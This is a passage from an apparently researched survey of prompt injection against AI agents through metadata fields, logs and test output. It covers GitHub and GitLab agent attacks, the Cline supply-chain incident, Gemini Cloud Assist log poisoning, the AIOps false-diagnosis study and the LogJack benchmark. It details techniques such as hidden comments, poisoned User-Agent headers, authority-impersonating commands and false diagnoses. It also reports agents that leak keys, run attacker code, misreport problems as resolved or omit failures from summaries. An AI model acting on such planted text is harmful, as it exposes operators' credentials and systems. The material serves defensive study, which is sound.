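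Claude Code Security Review inserted the pull request's title into its prompt without cleaning it and started the model without restricting its tools. The agent then reported the stolen keys as though they were a security finding. Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 (critical). Guan gives no score for the other two.

The Copilot attack differed in two ways. The planted text was in an HTML comment, which GitHub hides on the displayed page but keeps in the underlying text, so the agent read instructions that a person viewing the issue would not see. The attack also required somebody to assign the issue to Copilot, because the agent doesn't start work until then. The researchers got past all three protections GitHub had put around the agent to prevent credential theft.

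Anthropic told Guan that the action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". The company blocked one command used in the attack and added security advice to the documentation. Guan considers this inadequate because other commands can obtain the same information, and he would prefer a short list of permitted tools. Google accepted the report and paid for it.

GitHub first closed its report as a known issue that it could not reproduce. It reopened the case after Guan supplied evidence from the agent's code, then described the problem as a known architectural limitation. According to Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection*, GitHub had published plans in March for more narrowly scoped secrets and a firewall on outgoing traffic from GitHub Actions.

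Lyons (2026) reported in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* that none of the three had issued a CVE entry or a public advisory. Guan told her that some users had pinned their workflows to a vulnerable version. Those users would not get a fix automatically, and without an advisory they may not know they need one.

Guan calls his work the first public demonstration of a single injection pattern across three major vendors' agents. Daelman had described much the same pattern in four products four months earlier, although he published a full attack on only one. Guan added evidence of leaked keys from each agent and recorded how each vendor responded.

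GitHub withholds secrets from forks by default, so an outsider's pull request title can expose a project's stored keys only if the maintainers have made them available. Guan notes that some projects do this but does not estimate how many.

### Microsoft's analysis of the Claude Code action

Anthropic's main Claude Code action had a stronger defence than the security reviewer. When a project let users without write permission start the agent, the action ran shell commands in a sandbox (an isolated environment) and removed secrets from the settings those commands could see. Microsoft found that this protection did not cover the tool Claude uses to read files. The runner's operating system also makes a program's settings available as a file, and the file-reading tool ran outside the sandbox, so it could open that file and obtain the Anthropic API key.

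Microsoft tested this in its own lab, using the kind of text that arrives through an issue or comment. The text also got past the model's tendency to withhold keys and GitHub's automatic scan for leaked credentials. Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April 2026, and Anthropic released a fix on 5 May in Claude Code version 2.1.128. The file-reading tool now refuses to open several sensitive system files, regardless of who requests them.

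Like Docker's repairs to Ask Gordon, the fix limits what a misled model can obtain but does not change how the model reads the planted text. Each tool also needs its own protection. Anthropic had identified the right danger and guarded the shell, but a model that can't get a key from one tool may be able to get it from another.

Microsoft began the work after seeing injection attempts in public repositories that used agents from several vendors. In one attempt, someone opened an issue that looked like an ordinary feature request, and a triage agent found a documentation file and added markup designed to steal visitors' login sessions. The agent had a tool for opening pull requests, so the change needed only a merge to reach the live site. The repository was a fork of a large documentation project, and Microsoft believes the person was using it to test what worked. Microsoft reports no merge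 and no affected visitors.

### GitLab Duo and commit messages

Commit messages appear on most lists of dangerous fields, but there is less evidence for them than for titles and issue text. The best primary account is *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo Leads to Source Code Theft*, published in May 2025 by Legit Security, a software security vendor. The company's researchers tested Duo, the AI assistant of the code-hosting service GitLab, by hiding text in commit messages, issues, source code and merge requests (GitLab's equivalent of pull requests). Duo responded to the hidden text in all four.

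For the full theft, the researchers hid instructions in a different field, the source code of a merge request on a public project. When a user asked Duo an ordinary question about the file, Duo retrieved code from a private project that the user could open, and leaked it through an image address, as in the attack on Ask Gordon. Legit Security says an attacker could equally use a merge request's description, but it doesn't report a theft that began with a commit message.

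The attack worked only when a user asked Duo a question, and there is no report of an attack on a real user. Legit Security reported the problem on 12 February 2025. GitLab stopped Duo from displaying images and forms that point to outside addresses, and confirmed that it had fixed both the display flaw and the prompt injection. The published description of the patch covers only the display flaw.

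GitLab still warns customers in *Security threats in agentic systems* that malicious instructions can reach its agents through issue and merge request descriptions, among other sources.

### The Cline incident

Cline makes an open-source coding assistant with more than five million installations. On 21 December 2025 its maintainers added a Claude-based triage agent that ran on every new issue. The workflow let anyone with a GitHub account start the agent, using a setting that Daelman had called extremely dangerous a few weeks earlier. The workflow also inserted the issue's title into the prompt and gave the model shell access.

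The security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw that month. Khan's *Clinejection* describes a test on a copy of the repository. In every attempt, a planted title led the model, Claude Opus 4.5, to install software the tester had chosen.

Someone who controlled the triage agent could reach the tokens that publish Cline's software, even though Cline had restricted the workflow's GitHub token and the only other secret within direct reach was the Anthropic key. Workflows in the same repository shared a cache of files saved to speed up later builds. The nightly release workflow held the publishing tokens and loaded files from this cache, so an attacker could tamper with the files and wait for the nightly build to run them. The nightly tokens could also publish the main product.

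Khan reported this on 1 January 2026 and tried several more times to reach Cline. He published on 9 February, and the company removed the triage workflow the same day. Cline also believed it had replaced its credentials, but it later told Khan that staff had deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active.

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, an unauthorised party used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. GitLab's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026) records one change from the previous release, an added step that installed OpenClaw, an unrelated open-source AI agent. Cline published a corrected version about eight hours later. The security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads in that period, according to *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. Microsoft saw a small rise in OpenClaw installations that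 day.

People who installed the Cline update also received OpenClaw, an agent they had not asked for. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) says that "No malicious code was delivered," which is accurate in a narrow sense because OpenClaw is a legitimate program, but whoever held the token could have delivered something much worse.

The link between the release and the issue title is strong but mostly circumstantial. Khan found signs of tampering in Cline's nightly builds between 31 January and 3 February, before he published anything. On 10 February an anonymous correspondent told him that they had working Cline credentials. Khan calls the triage workflow the most obvious entry point but only presumes that the attacker used it. A separate investigation, *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, concludes that the attacker found Khan's test before he announced it and used the same flaw to steal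 the credentials. If that is correct, text in a metadata field led to software being installed on users' machines. Cline had five weeks' notice before the public disclosure.

### How common the attacks are, and how often they work

A census of GitHub suggests that prompt injection attempts are rare. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026), of the security company Radware, searched 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments for text that GitHub hides from human readers but an agent receives. They found 43 attacks, or about one in 3.3 million items, and 39 of the attacks were in issues.

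The attackers chose their targets with some care. More than half of the attacks addressed a project's own triage, review or build agent, and 19 were on repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. Nine attacks named the agent's tools or output fields, so the attackers had probably read the public workflow file. The most common aim was to steal credentials. Some attackers may have been researchers looking for bounties, since six attacks sent data to services that testers often use.

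When Nakibly and Babo checked on 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online and intact, including some in issues that the maintainers had closed. Closing an issue doesn't remove its text, so an agent that later searches old issues can still read it.

The count excludes visible text and all commit messages. It would have missed two of Guan's three attacks and the title that Khan tested on Cline's workflow, so it is a lower bound on injection attempts through these fields.

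Nakibly and Babo confirmed 2,281 items of hidden text addressed to agents. Most were harmless, and two thirds were notes that projects wrote to coordinate their own agents, which is one reason a project can't just delete such text (see the discussion of sanitising fields). The notes also create a risk, because anyone who can comment can write one. In ten projects, 47 of the notes recorded an approval, a readiness to merge or a skipped check. Nakibly and Babo saw no attacker copy a project's real format, and they did not test whether the agents check who wrote a note.

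They also replayed the 43 attacks against five models with simulated tools. Four never carried out the planted instruction. The fifth, OpenAI's small and fast gpt-5.6-luna, complied fully or partly with eight, or 19%. Seven of those eight targeted triage agents, and a project that runs a model on every new issue has good reason to choose a cheap one. Claude Opus 5.5 returned no answer in 22 of the 43 runs, which stops the theft but leaves the issue unsorted.

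Isbarov and colleagues tested older models on live workflows in temporary repositories. Attacks in the body of an issue or pull request mostly failed, and only three of nine models followed any of them. When a pull request instead added a file whose name makes the agent's software load it as the project's own instructions, seven of the nine models followed both attacks the researchers tried. Such a file isn't a metadata field, but it arrives with the same pull request, and a model that has learned to distrust descriptions may still follow it.

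The failed body attacks are weaker evidence of safety than they look, because Isbarov and colleagues ran each attack only five times, and five failures are statistically compatible with a true success rate as high as 43%. They also used a small set of prepared texts. None of their body attacks worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5, yet Khan's title attack worked every time on Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model of the same generation. The two studies used different wording, fields and workflows, any of which could explain the gap.

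## Log fields that record outside input

Outsiders can choose some of the text in a company's server logs, even though they normally cannot edit the logs themselves. Logs often record the browser name sent with a web request and the username entered in a failed login, even if no such user exists. Because the logging software writes this text to the log, the attacker does not need an account, a published image or a pull request.

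### How a stranger's words enter a log

*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) lists web addresses, browser names, message bodies, domain lookups and attempted usernames among the fields an outsider can fill. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), a design for AI-run investigations of intrusions, adds the names of files requested from cloud storage, because the requester chooses the name that the provider records.

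Errors are especially useful to an attacker because logs record the input that caused them, which engineers need to see. Without the attempted username, for example, an engineer could not tell whether a thousand failed logins all used the same name.

The defender also wants a record of hostile requests. Someone who plants text on a web page has to hope that an agent retrieves it, but Pandey and Bhujang point out that systems routinely log attempted break-ins. The same request can contain both the break-in attempt and text meant to hide it from the model that reviews the logs.

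In September 2025, Tom Neaves of the security company LevelBlue tested prompt injection through log fields on a model that summarised logs for security analysts. He planted text in a request's browser header and then in the requested address, and reported success with both. The address is easier to use because an attacker can type it into an ordinary browser. In January 2026, LevelBlue published a similar test using the username and domain fields of failed Windows logins. The planted text was meant to make a payroll workstation look responsible in the summary, so that an analyst would investigate the wrong machine.

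In *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a test set of 12,847 log entries, 2,569 of which contained planted text meant to hide activity, raise false alarms, leak information or take over the model's answer. Without special defences, the attacks succeeded 83.4% of the time on average across three commercial models. They succeeded 76.4% of the time when the researchers split the text across several entries, so limiting the length of each field may not help much.

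There is less evidence of real attackers doing this. Slides from a 2026 talk at Black Hat Asia, a security conference, state that people have observed injections aimed at AI-based analysis, but also raise the question of whether these injections are a realistic threat to security teams.

### Gemini Cloud Assist

Gemini Cloud Assist is an AI assistant for Google Cloud customers that can, among other things, explain log entries. Researchers at Tenable, a company that sells cloud and AI security products, noticed that it read the raw entries and not only metadata about them. They describe their test in Tenable's *The Trifecta* (2025):

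1. They sent a web request to a Cloud Function, a small program that Google runs on demand, belonging to a mock victim. The planted text was in the User-Agent header, where a browser normally identifies itself.
2. Google's logging service copied the header into a log entry.
3. Acting as the victim, the researchers asked Cloud Assist about the entry.
4. Cloud Assist included the attacker's message in its summary, with a clickable link to a phishing page (a page that imitates a trusted site to collect passwords).

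The injected text imitated the punctuation that ends the header field, so the model treated the rest of the injected text as if it were outside the log entry.

Tenable says that an operator could also trigger the attack without selecting the poisoned entry, by asking a general question that led Cloud Assist to search the logs, such as why an application was failing for some users. The planted text was hard to notice because the interface hid it until the operator expanded a section called "Additional prompt details".

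At the end of the demonstration, the mock victim entered their credentials on the attacker's phishing page. Tenable also described a more serious attack, in which the attacker would plant instructions for Cloud Assist to look up the customer's public resources or badly configured permissions and put the results in a link. Tenable wrote that this "should be possible" because the assistant had permission to query those resources, but did not report doing it. The data would reach the attacker only if the operator clicked the link.

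Tenable named ten Google Cloud services whose logs could carry a planted header, and suggested that an attacker could send requests containing one to every public service on Google Cloud. Tenable did not test this scenario either. SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini AI Hacks Involving Poisoned Logs, Search Results* likewise reports only the phishing link as demonstrated and quotes Tenable on the rest.

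Tenable's advisory, *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability*, rates the risk as medium and lists the disclosure dates. Tenable reported the problem on 19 December 2024. Google confirmed it on 2 January 2025 and paid a bounty on 6 February. On 5 March, eleven weeks after the report, Google said it had fixed the problem, and on 13 March it explained the fix. Tenable published the advisory on 19 March.

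Google's fix stopped all log summaries from showing links as clickable text. The operator now sees the full address next to the words that would have concealed it, so a misleading link is easier to spot and harder to follow by accident. As with Docker's fixes for Ask Gordon, the planted text still reaches the model, so a summary could still contain a false statement. An operator could also still copy the address by hand.

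### An outsider's text in an incident response

Tenable's attack depended on an operator clicking a link. In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, a USENIX Security 2026 paper on AI for IT operations (AIOps), Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues tested whether planted text could lead an agent to choose a harmful repair. Four of the six researchers work at RSAC Labs, part of the company that runs the RSA security conference, and two are at George Mason University.

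The attacker in this threat model is an outsider who can use only the target's public interface, such as its website. The attacker does not know which model or agent the target uses, which inputs it logs, or whether a person approves repairs. The attacker also cannot change old records or the code that writes new ones. The attack works only if at least one telemetry record includes something that came through the public interface.

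The attacker wants the agent to choose a repair that weakens the system, such as installing an old version of a program with a known flaw. The repair has to look ordinary, because an engineer may need to approve it.

The researchers' attack tool sends requests that are likely to fail, with the planted text in many of their fields. When the requests fail, the text can end up in telemetry, and the failures can trigger the alert that starts the agent. The agent then investigates a problem the attacker caused, using records that contain the attacker's explanation of it.

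The tests used AIOpsLab, a benchmark that runs realistic cloud applications for agents to manage. They covered all three of its applications (a social network made of more than twenty small services, an online astronomy shop and a hotel reservation system) and its two strongest agents, ReAct and Flash. ReAct alternates between reasoning and tool calls, while Flash also supervises the workflow and can learn from past failures. Each agent ran on either GPT-4o or GPT-4.1, and could read telemetry, run shell commands and submit a solution. An alert started the agent when the application returned more than 100 errors in a minute.

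In one example on the social network, the tool sent 120 requests and produced 29 telemetry records that contained the planted text. One of these records came from a request for a nonexistent page and contained the text in both the address and a header. Another came from an attempt to follow a nonexistent user, with the text in place of the username.

Across the main trials, the researchers counted about 75 tainted records per 100 requests on the social network, 22 on the hotel system and 5.5 on the astronomy shop. They do not explain why the example is so far below the social network's average. Even so, one tainted record may be enough for the attacker if the agent reads it.

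### How often the agents proposed the attacker's repair

The main evaluation included five trials of every combination of three applications, two agents, two models and three harmful repairs. The repairs were adding an untrusted source of software, downgrading a program to a vulnerable version, and weakening a security setting. The agent proposed the attacker's repair in 162 of the 180 trials (90%). The table adds up the trials from a longer version of the paper that Pasquini and colleagues released in 2025.

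| Setting | Successful attacks | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Social network | 58 of 60 | 97% |
| Astronomy shop | 55 of 60 | 92% |
| Hotel reservations | 49 of 60 | 82% |
| ReAct agent | 82 of 90 | 91% |
| Flash agent | 80 of 90 | 89% |
| GPT-4o | 86 of 90 | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 76 of 90 | 84% |

The choice of application made the largest difference. In the hotel system, an outsider's text could enter only one kind of record, which stored the addresses of web requests. The planted text was garbled there because web addresses replace spaces and many punctuation marks with codes. In the astronomy shop, the agent had more records that the attacker could not influence, so it was less likely to read a tainted one.

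The attack also worked when the agent was checking for problems on a schedule rather than responding to an alert. When the researchers repeated the test this way with Flash and GPT-4.1, the combination that had resisted best, the attack succeeded in 11 of 15 trials.

A second model, OpenAI's o4-mini, decided whether each submitted repair matched the attacker's aim. The researchers checked 20 of its decisions by hand and found no mistakes. An attack counted as a success whether the agent only proposed such a repair or carried it out, so the 90% is not the share of systems that an attacker took over. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) goes somewhat further than this measurement when it says the attack steered agents into compromising their own clusters.

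The applications had no real fault during the trials, so the agents had no evidence of one to weigh against the planted explanation. This is realistic when the attacker causes the alert, but an agent that finds a full disk or a crashed database may give less weight to a strange log entry. The main evaluation did not test that case.

### Planted commands and false diagnoses

The wording of the planted text affected the attack's success more than any setting in the table. Pasquini and colleagues also tried ten well-known injection phrases, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions, on the social network with ReAct and GPT-4o. They paired each phrase with the same kind of harmful repair and delivered it the same way. None of these attacks succeeded, whereas a false diagnosis had succeeded in all 15 trials with the same application, agent and model.

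The agent identified the planted command as malicious in 53.6% of the runs and often recommended measures against the attacker. In another 42.9%, it ignored the command and worked on the errors. It ran out of turns in the remaining 3.6%.

An attacker who plants a false diagnosis gives the agent a plausible cause for the errors and a repair that would seem to fix it. The agent can act on the diagnosis without abandoning its task, which is to find a cause and a repair. Pasquini and colleagues call this kind of attack "adversarial reward-hacking". Reward hacking usually means that an AI system finds a shortcut that technically satisfies its goal without doing the intended work, and here the attacker supplies the shortcut.

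Prompt injection usually depends on a model mistaking data for an instruction, but a false diagnosis in a log can succeed even when the model treats the whole log as data, because the model may still believe it. Training a model to disobey commands in tool results therefore does not teach it to doubt explanations in them. The planted text did recommend a repair, but so do many genuine error messages, and an agent that ignored all such advice would miss useful information.

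Advice about repairing a web server does not belong in a username, so its presence there was a clue. The agents sometimes noticed this clue but usually missed it.

Detection tools had similar trouble. The researchers ran the false diagnoses past three guardrail classifiers, separate models or services that flag suspected injections. Microsoft's PromptShields and Meta's Prompt-Guard2 flagged none of them, and a research system called DataSentinel flagged 15%. The classifiers raised no false alarms on clean text, but these attacks did not resemble the ones they were trained to detect. The researchers' own defence, AIOpsShield, replaces outsiders' text before the agent reads it (the discussion of sanitising fields describes how) and does not try to recognise attacks.

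The comparison is somewhat uneven because the ten commands were stock phrases, several of them written for chatbots, while the researchers tailored the false diagnoses to each application. A command tailored with the same care might have done better than 0%.

Pandey and Bhujang's results support this caution. They tested GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, with 120 malicious log entries in each condition. When the model labeled entries without special protection, a blunt command to disregard its instructions never made it label an attack as harmless. A command written as if it came from a security administrator did so 68% of the time. A command can apparently work if it seems to come from someone with the authority to give it.

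Text that imitated the end of the log and a finished verdict worked in only 17% of cases when the model assigned a label, but in 96% when it wrote a summary. The model rarely called the attack harmless explicitly. More often, it left the attack out, described it mildly or concluded that nobody needed to act. An operator who searched the summaries for explicit false verdicts would therefore miss nearly all of these failures.

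### True details in a false diagnosis

The agents sometimes made the false diagnosis more convincing. In one trial on the social network, a Flash agent running on GPT-4o listed the available metrics and read three of them, on network errors, dropped packets and memory. It then retrieved the web server's logs, which contained the planted text. After one query for traces, it submitted the attacker's explanation and repair.

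The submission also included the web server's exact version, which was not in the planted text. The agent had found it in the system and presented it as part of the cause. Pasquini and colleagues often saw agents add such details.

An engineer who reviews the proposal may check the version number because it is the easiest part to check. The number is correct and does not appear on any public page, so it suggests that the agent investigated properly. But it confirms only which program is running, not whether that program caused the errors.

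In this example, an experienced engineer might have caught the mistake. The false diagnosis was that the server's encryption support had caused a rise in "page not found" errors, but a server can send that error only after it has received and understood the request. Somebody had actually caused the errors by requesting pages that did not exist. The trials had no human reviewers, so they did not measure how many engineers would notice. An attacker could also choose a false cause that is harder to rule out.

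A false diagnosis can also gain credibility by passing from one agent to another. Tenet Security, a startup that sells protection for AI agents, demonstrated this in August 2026 with the error-tracking service Sentry. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* reports that Sentry's agent, Seer, read a fake error report and repeated the attacker's fix as its own finding. A coding agent then followed Seer's advice and ran the attacker's program. It had less reason to treat the advice as an outsider's because it came from Seer, a trusted source.

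### Newer models

The Pasquini evaluation tested model versions from August 2024 and April 2025, which are old by the standards of late 2026. Unlike most leading models now, neither reasons at length before answering. The exact success rates are therefore weak evidence about current systems.

Pasquini and colleagues saw signs that more capable models are safer, since the attack succeeded less often on GPT-4.1 than on GPT-4o. Most of that gap comes from the hotel system, where the planted text arrived garbled and the attack succeeded 70% of the time on GPT-4.1 and 93% on GPT-4o. On the other two applications together, the rates were 92% and 97%. GPT-4.1 may have been better at rejecting text that looked broken without being much better at doubting a clearly written false explanation. It also took more turns on the hotel system, coming close to the 35-turn limit in some settings, and the researchers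 counted any trial that ran out of turns as a failed attack.

Flash's extra reasoning steps did not help much either. Its attack success rate was only two percentage points below ReAct's. Reasoning trained into a model may work better than steps added by the surrounding software, but these trials cannot show that.

The best evidence on a newer model comes from another Tenet demonstration, which used logs from Cloudflare, a company that filters web traffic for its customers. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* explains that Cloudflare's firewall blocked a malicious request and copied it word for word into its log. The request's User-Agent header contained a false security finding. When an analyst asked an agent to review the blocked request, the agent tried to fix the supposed problem by changing domain settings to point to the attacker, then reported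 the issue as resolved.

According to SC Media, this worked in 90% of attempts on Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6. SecurityWeek reports nine successes in ten attempts. Ten attempts are too few for a precise rate but enough to show that the problem did not end with GPT-4.1. In *LogJack*, the same model never ran a planted command word for word. The two tests used different tasks and software, so this is not a controlled comparison, but the results are consistent with models having learned to refuse planted commands faster than to question planted findings.

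The agent also needed permission to change the domain settings. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* (2026) opens by saying that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable, but its figures show how many use Cloudflare (42%) or the monitoring service Datadog (48%). These customers have not necessarily connected an agent with the necessary permissions. According to SC Media, Tenet found at least 48 organisations with a potentially exposed Cloudflare setup, including six confirmed Fortune 500 companies.

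Tenet's attacks on Datadog and Sentry used entire fake reports rather than a copied field. Companies often leave certain Datadog and Sentry keys visible on their websites so that visitors' browsers can report errors, and anyone with such a key can submit a fake report. In June 2026, The Next Web's *Agentjacking* covered an earlier version of the Sentry attack, in which coding agents ran the attacker's program even after being told to ignore such reports.

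A more capable model might compare a suggested cause with other evidence, or notice that a field meant for a browser's name contains advice. It might also be better at finding true details to support a false cause it has already accepted. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the agent checks the diagnosis before planning the repair.

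## How often models act on text planted in operational records

Each of the tests on log fields used only a few models and its own software and wording, so comparing their success rates reveals little about how much models differ. In April 2026 Harsh Shah, who works at Amazon but did the research independently, published *LogJack*, a benchmark that gives every model the same records. Shah tested eight models from seven companies.

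### The records and the test agent

Shah wrote 42 records by hand and stored them as real resources in AWS. Shah planted a command in 32 of them, and the other ten are harmless controls.

| Category | Records with a planted command | Harmless records |
|---|---|---|
| Application logs in CloudWatch, AWS's logging service | 13 | 4 |
| Error reports in Parameter Store, an AWS service that holds settings | 6 | 2 |
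| Output from build pipelines | 6 | 2 |
| Logs of Lambda functions, small programs that AWS runs on demand | 4 | 2 |
| CloudTrail events, which record actions in an AWS account | 3 | 0 |

The planted text comes in three styles. Obvious text is worded as a system override. Disguised text looks like a company's own repair procedure, with a made-up document number. Obfuscated text breaks the command across several lines or puts it inside JSON. The commands would give an account more permissions, send data outside, change settings, create resources or, in six of the records, run the attacker's own code.

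The test agent had three tools for reading records and two for running commands. The software around the agent intercepted each command instead of running it, and compared it with a list of patterns for dangerous actions, such as changing permissions, reading credentials or deleting data. A trial ended at the first match and lasted at most eight turns.

Each model read each record five times under each of three prompts. The standard prompt allowed the model to investigate and fix problems. The restrictive prompt added an instruction to report findings and not execute any fixes, while the encouraging prompt included an instruction to execute a fix as soon as the model identified one. Each combination of model and prompt had 160 trials with planted text and 50 with harmless records, for a total of 5,040 trials across all combinations.

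### Hijack rate and influence rate

*LogJack* scores attacks in two ways. The hijack rate is the share of trials in which the first dangerous command matched the planted one word for word. The influence rate is the share in which the model ran any dangerous command. The table shows both rates under the standard prompt. It also shows how often each model detected an injection, and how often it ran a dangerous command after reading a harmless record.

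| Model | Hijack rate | Influence rate | Detected the injection | Dangerous command on harmless records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 86.2% | 99.4% | 0% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 53.8% | 88.1% | 6% | 2% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 52.5% | 62.5% | 9% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next (Alibaba) | 33.1% | 41.2% | 9% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B (Mistral) | 15.6% | 57.5% | 10% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | 11.9% | 42.5% | 21% | 0% |
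| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 8.8% | 15.6% | 80% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 0.0% | 19.4% | 72% | 0% |

With the same records, tools and prompt, the hijack rate ranged from 0% to 86.2% depending on the model.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran a planted command, but in 31 of the 160 trials it ran other dangerous commands that it had composed while investigating or repairing the supposed problem. It ran no dangerous commands after reading the harmless records, so the planted text probably prompted most of them. These commands may not help an attacker who wants one particular account to gain permissions, but the operator still has an agent that takes risky actions because of what a stranger wrote.

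The two measures also rank the models differently. Devstral 2's hijack rate was less than half of Qwen's, but its influence rate was clearly higher. Claude Opus 4.6, not Sonnet, had the lowest influence rate.

Both rates probably miss some cases. Each trial stopped at the first dangerous command, so nobody knows whether Sonnet would have gone on to run the planted command in any of those 31 trials. The hijack rate also excludes planted commands that the model edited. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised a planted command as suspicious, removed the outside address it contained, and ran the rest, which would have changed a production setting. Shah calls this "sanitize and execute". It may explain part of the gap between Gemini's two rates, but the paper does not count how often it happened.

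### Obeying a log that nobody has tampered with

Llama ran a dangerous command in 22 of its 50 trials on harmless records, so at least five of the ten records led it to do so. Some of these records describe resolved incidents and the steps engineers took to fix them. Shah added them to see whether a model would rerun the old commands. A model that does so has mistaken a history of past work for instructions, with no attacker involved.

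Some of Llama's 99.4% influence rate therefore probably comes from a tendency to do what logs describe. But subtracting 44% would not isolate the attacker's contribution, because the harmless records differ from the others in more than the planted text.

Claude Opus 4.6 ran dangerous commands slightly more often on harmless records (18%) than on records with planted text (15.6%), so its influence rate alone is no evidence that planted text made it more dangerous. But in 14 trials it ran the attacker's own command, which a harmless record can't cause.

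In one case, Devstral 2 ran the planted command in all five trials, explaining that "The resolution is documented in the logs." The command would have widened an account's permissions. An injection filter would not fix this, because an agent that follows instructions in logs will also follow outdated or mistaken ones.

### Detecting an injection and acting anyway

Models acted on planted text much more often when it was well disguised. GPT-4o ran the planted command in all five trials with one disguised record and in none of the five with an obvious one. Pasquini and colleagues similarly found that false diagnoses worked more often than stock phrases.

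The two Claude models detected far more injections than the others but still ran dangerous commands. Shah concludes from this that detecting an attack and resisting it are separate abilities. The totals do not quite prove this, because all the dangerous commands could have come in trials where the model failed to detect the injection. Sonnet failed to detect it in 45 trials and ran dangerous commands in 31, while Opus failed to detect it in 32 and ran dangerous commands in 25.

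The edited command from Gemini is better evidence because the model recognised the problem and acted on the planted text in the same trial. The same thing happened in a few of Khodayari and colleagues' web-page tests, so an operator can't assume that an agent that warns about planted text didn't act on it.

### Instructions not to act and instructions not to trust

The restrictive prompt worked well for most models. Llama's hijack rate fell from 86.2% to 30.0%, Gemini's fell to 1.9%, and no other model exceeded 0.6%. Under this prompt, no model ran a dangerous command on a harmless record. The prompt therefore stopped Llama from acting on ordinary logs, but not always from acting on planted text. Llama still tried to run the attacker's code in seven of 30 trials.

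The drawback is that the agent no longer repairs anything. This suits an agent that only diagnoses problems, but its operator could also remove the tools for running commands, which would protect Llama too.

Telling agents to distrust the records seems to help much less. TechSpective (2026) reports that Tenet Security, the startup behind the Sentry and Cloudflare attacks, told agents in their system prompts to treat tool output as untrusted, but that the agents ran the malicious code anyway. According to Tenet, the agent treats the fix as the result of its own investigation, so it doesn't apply the warning about outside data to it.

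That would explain the difference between the two instructions. A model can obey "do not execute any fixes" without judging where an idea came from. A warning about untrusted data helps only if the model notices that the idea came from the data. This is a conjecture, because Tenet gives no counts and *LogJack* did not test a prompt about trust.

Encouraging the agent to act had a smaller and less consistent effect. On the six records that contained the attacker's own code, successful attacks on GPT-4o rose from 22 to 28 out of 30 trials, and those on Kimi rose from five to nine. Successful attacks on Llama fell from 29 to 19, which Shah does not explain. Neither Claude model ran the attacker's code under any of the three prompts.

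### Guardrail classifiers and log formatting

Shah also sent the text of each tool result to guardrail classifiers, which recorded a verdict without blocking anything. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield flagged one of the 32 planted records, an obvious one. Google Cloud's Model Armor flagged none. An open-source classifier from the security company ProtectAI flagged one planted record and one harmless record. Amazon's Bedrock guardrail has no score because it does not inspect tool results.

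When Shah presented the same planted text without the surrounding log, every guardrail caught it. Shah's explanation is that timestamps, service names and error traces make the text look like routine operations, while developers train classifiers on blunt phrases that order a model to ignore its instructions. Dilution could also explain the result, because removing the log shortens the input and the planted text then fills more of it. The test does not separate this effect from that of formatting. Either way, a classifier's score on isolated attack phrases is a poor guide to its performance on logs.

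Pasquini and colleagues' false diagnoses also got past Microsoft's classifier. Shah reported the Model Armor failure to Google, which replied that guardrail bypasses "are not in scope" for its reward programme, regardless of severity. Shah also filed a report with Microsoft.

### How far the LogJack rates carry over

The confidence intervals in *LogJack* are too narrow for predicting how a model will respond to new text. For an attack that never succeeds in $n$ independent trials, the upper end of a 95% interval is $1 - 0.025^{1/n}$. With $n = 160$, this gives 2.3%, the upper limit Shah reports for Sonnet. But the 160 trials were 32 texts repeated five times each, and repeats of the same text tend to give the same result. If they always did, $n$ would effectively be 32 and the limit would be about 11%.

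One person wrote all the records from experience of cloud operations and assigned the difficulty labels by judgement. The text wasn't tailored to a particular model, as a determined attacker's might be, so the rates could be higher in practice. But the test agent could issue any AWS or shell command. Many production agents have narrower tools, so Shah describes the results as an upper bound on the attack's impact on those agents.

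The scoring is also rough. A list of patterns can miss a harmful command in an unusual form, or count a sensible repair as dangerous because it changes permissions. Shah did not validate the patterns and suggests that a language model might classify commands more reliably. The patterns matter more for the influence rate and the results on harmless records than for the hijack rate, since running the planted command is always a failure.

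### A customer's note in a failed software test

A test result is another operational record that can contain text written by an outsider. *Cypress Failures Are Untrusted Input to the AI Agent Triaging Them* (Mikhalev, 2026) describes an agent that reads failed tests and writes a summary for an engineering team. Vladimir Mikhalev, an infrastructure engineer, built the agent as a demonstration, and no company uses it in production.

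The path into the agent's prompt was an ordinary order form:

1. A customer typed a long delivery note, which began as a normal instruction to the courier and then addressed the AI assistant.
2. The orders page should have shortened the note to 40 characters but did not.
3. Cypress, a tool that tests web pages automatically, reported the failure. Its message showed the text it had expected and the text it found, so it quoted all 407 characters of the note.
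4. The failed run triggered the agent, which read the message as part of its prompt.

The note contained instructions for the agent to leave the failure out of its summary, send details of the run to an outside address, call two tools it had no reason to use, and post a link containing the run's data in the team's chat. An agent can leave out a failure without network access or a stolen password, but the omission could lead a team to release broken software.

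Mikhalev ran the test 55 times between 8 and 29 November 2026 with three open models. One model acted on the note in 156 of its 165 triages (about 95%). The other two did so in 12 and 9 triages, but they copied the note into nearly every summary they wrote, so it could still mislead someone who read one.

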